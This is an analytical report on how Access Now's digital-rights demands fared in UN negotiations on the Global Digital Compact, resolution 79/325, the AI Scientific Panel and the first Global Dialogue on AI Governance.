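|---|---|---|
| A ban on biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, with no exemption for police or security agencies | No ban. In the commitments on trust and safety, states promise that their laws on surveillance will be "in compliance with international law" | Absent |
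| A moratorium on spyware and other targeted surveillance technology | No moratorium, only the same general promise about surveillance laws | Absent |
| Human rights due diligence by companies | Paragraph 25(a): a call on technology companies and developers to apply "human rights due diligence and impact assessments" | Adopted |
| Support for a digital human rights advisory service run by OHCHR, the UN human rights office | Paragraph 24: states "acknowledge" OHCHR's efforts to give such advice on request, with existing and voluntary funds | Weakened |
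| Protection of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) from replacement or encroachment by another forum | In the commitments on internet governance, the IGF is the "primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues" | Adopted, with a narrower scope than in earlier drafts |
| "Secure" in place of "safe" | Paragraph 4: a "safe and secure" digital future | Weakened: "secure" is in, but so is "safe" |

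States weakened the wording on surveillance early. The zero draft would have committed them to keep surveillance laws consistent with international norms on privacy, free expression and due process. The first revision, in May 2024, required consistency only with "international law" (Digital Watch reproduces both drafts). Two months later, Access Now asked in its July brief for the tests of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. States had already accepted three of those tests for targeted surveillance in resolution 78/213. They had not agreed to a moratorium, so the resolution gave Access Now no precedent for that stronger demand.

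Support for OHCHR's advisory service weakened more gradually. In the zero draft, states asked the Secretary-General for a proposal to set it up. In Revision 1, they would "support" his call for the service, but with voluntary funding. The final text replaced "support" with "acknowledge", which commits them to nothing. Because the service relies on voluntary funding, OHCHR may not be able to help every government that asks.

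States recognised the IGF as the main forum of its kind and did not create a rival to it. Access Now had asked for this in March, although the two new AI bodies in the Compact could still take over some of the discussion. In the July brief, ECNL and the other signatories objected that Revision 3 had replaced "public policy issues related to the Internet" with "Internet governance issues", which could exclude broader subjects from the forum's agenda. States kept the narrower phrase.

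Access Now's clearest success was on due diligence. It wanted the Compact to make companies consult civil society during their assessments, but the Compact does not, and no one checks whether companies carry out the assessments. States also commit to using due diligence themselves as one of their safeguards against harm to human rights.

### Gains, losses and the need for consensus

Soon after the Compact was adopted, Peter Micek, Access Now's general counsel and UN advocacy manager, assessed it in CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*. He called its emphasis on human rights "a major victory" and welcomed its support for encryption and the IGF. He also counted the mention of OHCHR's service as a gain, despite the service's limited funding. He thought the Compact contained no groundbreaking principles but brought existing ones together.

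Micek was disappointed by the wording on big technology companies, climate change and the protection of civilians. He thought the Compact was weaker on internet shutdowns than earlier UN resolutions, because states only promised to refrain from shutdowns, whereas the resolutions condemned them. Resolution 78/213 partly supports him, since the General Assembly condemned blanket shutdowns in it, but only in the preamble.

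He also told CIVICUS that the Compact failed to recognise gender-based violence through technology as a critical risk. This seems too harsh, since the Compact does commit states to countering such violence. ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories made the fairer criticism that states did not apply a gender perspective throughout the text. Women's rights and digital rights groups had proposed ten feminist principles for this purpose a year earlier.

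Governments had reasons to prefer weaker wording. The Compact was part of a package that all UN members were supposed to accept, and more than ten of them broke the silence procedure in the summer of 2024, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Russia then submitted a last-minute amendment to the wider package, the Pact for the Future, so the co-facilitators needed wording that no government would block. A promise to comply with "international law" suits almost every government, including those that have not joined the main human rights treaties. The Compact covers internet access, data and the digital economy as well as AI, and the civil society signatories accepted that states could not have reviewed each topic in full.

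The need for consensus explains the missing spyware moratorium better than it explains the missing AI clause, because states had already accepted that clause twice without a vote. They may have judged it differently in a broader negotiation, where a government can withhold agreement to one sentence to gain something on data or development funding. Or perhaps no government cared enough to insist on it. The talks were private, so it is impossible to know.

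### How influence could be shown

Micek complained that "it was unclear how our submissions were captured in the final text". Many groups had spent a lot of time on the consultations and wondered whether anyone had considered their input. This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether Access Now had any effect.

The change from "safe" to "safe and secure" followed a request from Access Now, but the drafters could easily have added the word without reading its form. The co-facilitators' list of possible elements in February 2024 had "an inclusive, open, safe, digital future". Access Now asked for "secure" on 8 March, and the zero draft of 1 April included it. The list had already used "secure" elsewhere, as Access Now noted, and the General Assembly had used "safe, secure" in resolution 78/213.

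The other successes could also have come from several sources. States had called for due diligence in resolution 78/213, and the UN Guiding Principles already included it. Engineers and internet organisations also wanted to protect the IGF. The Secretary-General had proposed the advisory service himself. Access Now may have influenced that idea earlier, through the roundtable on digital human rights that it helped lead, but its support in 2024 is not evidence of where the proposal came from.

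Stronger evidence of influence would be an unusual phrase that appeared first in an Access Now submission and later in a draft, a diplomat's confirmation that they took a proposal from Access Now, or a government's written amendments that matched one. No such evidence is known for the demands in the table. The failures don't prove that Access Now had no effect, because its lobbying may have helped keep a sentence on encryption or the IGF from becoming even weaker.

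The co-facilitators could have made this easier to judge by publishing, with each draft, the main proposals they had received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. US federal agencies have to respond to significant public comments when they issue a regulation. Diplomats would probably resist such a rule at the UN because it could reveal which governments had objected to which proposals.

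## From the Advisory Body to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue but left out most of the details. In a separate negotiation in 2025, governments decided who would sit on the Panel, where the Dialogue would meet and what each could produce. Access Now gave them a full design for both bodies. Although it wants binding rules on AI, it asked that neither body make policy recommendations.

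### The Advisory Body's two reports

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue resemble proposals from the Advisory Body, which Secretary-General António Guterres appointed on 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from industry, government, academia and civil society, according to Tech Policy Press, and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then a Spanish state secretary responsible for AI, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive.

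The Advisory Body published an interim report within two months, on 21 December. It described seven functions that international institutions should carry out. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) lists "developing binding accountability norms", monitoring risks and coordinating responses to emergencies among them. The members also wanted to anchor AI governance in human rights law. They were close to Access Now on both binding norms and human rights.

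The public could comment until 31 March 2024. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group that often signs letters with Access Now, sent a submission, as did another regular partner, the Association for Progressive Communications (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024). Access Now has no known submission. Its only known criticism of the interim report is a sentence in the April 2024 joint statement, published by Derechos Digitales, in which the nine signatories regretted that the report did not address how to close the digital divide or fund that work. Access Now's work on the Compact at the time may explain its silence, but it missed an opportunity to defend the function on binding norms.

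*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, published in September, does not include that function among its seven recommendations. These were a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The members discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one. Their strongest argument for involving the UN was about representation. Seven countries had joined all seven of a group of prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, while 118 countries had joined none.

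That month, Access Now called on governments to start "acting on" the report's findings. It quoted the Advisory Body's view that human rights law applies to AI but did not mention the loss of the binding norms. Access Now also wanted particular uses of AI prohibited, which none of the seven recommendations would do.

### Access Now's design

Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 negotiation. Laura O'Brien summarised Access Now's position at an online consultation on 18 February, and Access Now (2025) set it out in full in a written submission two days later.

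Access Now wanted a Panel "fully independent and free from political influence", with experts in fields such as human rights, labour and the environment as well as computing. The UN would publish an open call for candidates, and an independent committee would choose among them. The Panel would publish at least two reports a year, hold quarterly consultations and accept formal comments on its drafts. Several UN agencies would share the secretariat, so that no single agency controlled the work.

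The Panel would not recommend policy or aim for consensus. Access Now borrowed this position from a European Union statement, which asked the Panel to synthesise existing research. However, Access Now also wanted the Panel to conduct human rights impact assessments, which go beyond synthesis. Properly assessing a facial recognition system, for example, requires finding out how the police use it and talking to the people it has misidentified. A panel of part-time experts could review such assessments but would struggle to conduct many itself. A finding that a system violates human rights would also come very close to a policy recommendation to stop using it.

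The proposed membership is also hard to reconcile with independence. Access Now wanted equal representation for five groups, including government, and suggested the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, whose members are states, as a possible model. A panel that reserves seats for governments is not obviously free from political influence, even if the people they nominate can still think for themselves.

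Access Now wanted to place the Global Dialogue under the IGF and involve the forum's national and regional meetings. The Dialogue would concentrate on training and sharing information and, like the Panel, would "avoid making policy recommendations". Yet Access Now also gave it the task of "defining appropriate due diligence, prevention, mitigation, and redress policies and mechanisms", which seems hard to do without recommending policies.

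To support the IGF, Access Now quoted the Compact's description of it as the main platform for "Internet governance issues". Access Now and its allies had criticised that phrase as too narrow, and a government could reply that much of AI policy has little to do with governing the internet. By July 2025, during the review of the World Summit on the Information Society, Access Now had a better argument, which was that the IGF's mandate had grown in practice to cover digital governance more broadly. It also asked governments then to make the forum permanent with steady funding.

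### The joint letter on the zero draft

Access Now was worried by the zero draft of the terms for the two bodies, dated 19 March 2025. With six other organisations and three academics and researchers, it signed the *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter dated 4 April. The signatories counted one mention of human rights in the draft, in a paragraph on the Dialogue, and found no reference to the UN Guiding Principles or to a role for OHCHR.

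The draft divided the Panel into a committee of experts and an "Advisory Committee" elected by the General Assembly. The signatories feared that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" what the experts wrote. They also objected to holding the first Dialogue in New York that September because of the risks campaigners from poorer countries would face, and suggested Geneva instead.

The draft described the Dialogue as both "multistakeholder" and "intergovernmental". The signatories argued that governments should not use it to "further regulate AI through intergovernmental negotiated outcomes", since this would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. But they also complained that the draft did not address what the Dialogue might do about predictive policing and emotion recognition, despite growing calls to prohibit AI uses that are incompatible with human rights.

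### What governments adopted

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The table compares the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) with the requests in Access Now's submission and the April letter.

| Request | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An independent Panel | Paragraphs 1 and 2: 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and must keep disclosing conflicts of interest | Largely met |
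| An open call and an independent selection committee | Paragraph 3: an open call with published criteria, but the Secretary-General proposes the list, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appoints | Half met |
| Human rights impact assessments by the Panel | Paragraph 1(a): scientific assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", with no reference to human rights | Not met |
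| Two reports a year and formal comments on drafts | Paragraph 1: one annual report, optional thematic briefs, up to two updates a year to the General Assembly and informal consultation of outside experts | Mostly not met |
| No policy recommendations from the Panel | Paragraph 1(a): the annual report is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Met |
| A Dialogue under the IGF | Paragraphs 5 and 6: the Dialogue meets alongside other UN events, and the IGF is not among them | Not met |
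| No recommendations or negotiated text from the Dialogue | Paragraph 7: the Co-Chairs write a summary. Paragraph 8: the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" | Met only for the first Dialogue |
| Human rights as the foundation, with a role for OHCHR | Paragraph 4(e): human rights are one of seven topics for the Dialogue. OHCHR does not appear | Mostly not met |
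| Geneva instead of New York | Paragraph 6: an informal launch in New York in 2025, then Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Partly met |

After five months of negotiation, the text still mentioned human rights only once, in paragraph 4(e), which lists them with subjects such as open-source software. Even a single mention would have given Access Now most of what it wanted if it had made human rights law the basis for both bodies. The resolution also excludes military AI from the work of both bodies, as the Compact does.

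The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, cared most about training, access to technology and a fair say in making the rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Those concerns shaped much of the text.

Governments' biggest improvement to the zero draft was dropping the elected Advisory Committee. Access Now and the other signatories had asked for safeguards against this kind of political control, but so had others. The European Union said at the adoption that it had consistently made the Panel's scientific independence a priority, and its votes and diplomats probably had more influence than the signatories' letter.

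### The Panel and the American objection

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the Panel. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 on Guterres's list. Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who he said had links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how to handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish those procedures, though the resolution does not require this.

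The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has members from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Ethiopia as well as richer countries, in line with Access Now's request for geographical balance. Its Co-Chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning that advanced AI could escape human control. In 2024, Access Now had dismissed such risks as science fiction.

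Governments would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and two countries abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

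Kratsios (2026), the White House science adviser, was blunter that month in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, telling the meeting in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI policy must be local, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He said the Global Dialogue was one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear".

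Neither body can regulate anyone, so the complaint about overreach is exaggerated when applied to them. It is more relevant to the treaty or other binding rules that Access Now wants. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and a treaty without the United States would not bind the government best placed to control them. The American delegate listed human rights among the UN's "core missions", so Access Now can argue that applying human rights law to AI is ordinary UN work. That argument is unlikely to change American policy while the government rejects global governance of AI altogether.

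### The first Dialogue

Before the Dialogue met, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) submitted its views on 7 May. The coalition wanted the Dialogue to "issue recommendations on prohibited AI practices and use cases". It also wanted standards that would implement OHCHR's calls for moratoria on high-risk AI. Fifteen months earlier, Access Now had asked for a Dialogue that made no recommendations.

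The coalition also dropped its request for the IGF to host the Dialogue, and instead suggested using the forum's December 2026 meeting to evaluate the first Dialogue and prepare for the second. It wanted at least half of the speaking time to go to participants from outside government. It also wanted a civil society liaison to support the Co-Chairs, including when they drafted their summary.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 1,000 organisations and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy for civil society. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres asked for common safety baselines for the most advanced systems and said that humans must make decisions in areas such as justice and policing.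 He also wanted international law to ban weapons that kill without human control, although military AI was outside the Dialogue's mandate.

The next day, Access Now called for binding standards on surveillance technology and AI, without saying who should write them, and for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of the laws of war. It also asked for more open sharing of AI models, with safeguards, so that poorer countries could build their own expertise.

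The Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. (ODET is the UN's office for digital technologies.) Participants broadly agreed that:

- AI could help development if people weigh its benefits against its risks;
- gaps in computing power, skills and data hold many countries back;
- governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system;
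- no government or company can govern AI alone.

None of these is a ban or a binding standard, and few governments would have objected to them before the meeting. The Co-Chairs had no mandate to go much further. The third is a modest gain for Access Now because it applies human rights to every stage from design to use.

Five civil society coalitions, including Access Now's, wanted more in the summary. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), dated 31 July, they complained that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They asked the Co-Chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, some forms of social scoring, AI that enables lethal force, and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last of these is a central concern of the safety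 groups that Access Now had criticised, but the coalitions signed collectively, so this does not prove that Access Now has changed its mind about those groups.

### Who would write the binding rules?

Access Now's wish for binding rules is compatible with its design for the Panel. Scientists can report that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with darker skin and leave campaigners to recommend a ban. The scientists' findings may be more credible if they have no policy to promote. The five coalitions did something similar in July, when they cited the Panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies accountable and then asked governments to cooperate on fixing it.

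The position on the Dialogue is harder to defend, because a treaty is itself negotiated between governments. Access Now has not publicly explained how its demands fit together, but its documents suggest an answer.

Much of the law that Access Now relies on already exists. The expert committees that oversee human rights treaties can explain how it applies to AI, and national parliaments can turn it into detailed bans. The Dialogue would then only need to share information and connect the people doing this work. The April 2025 letter supports this reading, since its signatories wanted both new bodies to coordinate with the treaty committees and other UN human rights mechanisms.

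Access Now probably also distrusted closed negotiations. Months earlier, governments had finished the Compact in private and left out the clause on AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The IGF does not negotiate texts, so a Dialogue held there could not have produced another weak text. This motive is inferred. The April letter gave duplication as the reason and named the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Security Council as places already working on AI regulation. That reason is unconvincing, because resolutions of the first two generally do not bind states, and the Security Council is even less open to civil society than the negotiations on the Compact were.

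The main weakness in this explanation is that Access Now has not named a forum for writing the new rules. The treaty committees can interpret existing law but cannot add to it or bind countries that never joined the treaties. A national ban on selling spyware does not stop a company in another country from selling it. In April 2024, Access Now and its partners encouraged states to develop an AI resolution within the UN human rights system, but it would not be binding. The Council of Europe's convention is binding and open to countries outside Europe, but Access Now has condemned its exemptions.

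A negotiation between governments can be fairly open. When states prepared the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, they gave non-governmental organisations 12 of the 40 places in the working group set up to draft the text. States can also adopt a treaty without consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and the General Assembly then adopted it by a vote. Access Now could ask for a similar process on surveillance technology, where its demands are most specific. Some major powers would probably stay out, but the treaty would still bind the states that joined.

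The coalition's May 2026 submission only partly closes the gap. Parliaments could copy a recommendation on prohibited uses from the Dialogue, but it would not bind them. Access Now may have accepted this approach because resolution 79/325 had already provided for governments to agree on common understandings, or it may have compromised with the coalition's other 24 members.

The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are responsible for those talks. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026. The Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the common understandings will feed into the review of the Compact. Access Now has made no known statement on how governments should conduct the talks. Its most recent known post on AI, from 21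 October, is about openness in AI development.

Governments will probably write a negotiated text even if Access Now opposes one, as it did in 2025. If it pushes for a list of prohibited uses, it may get weaker wording than the clause that states accepted in resolution 78/265.
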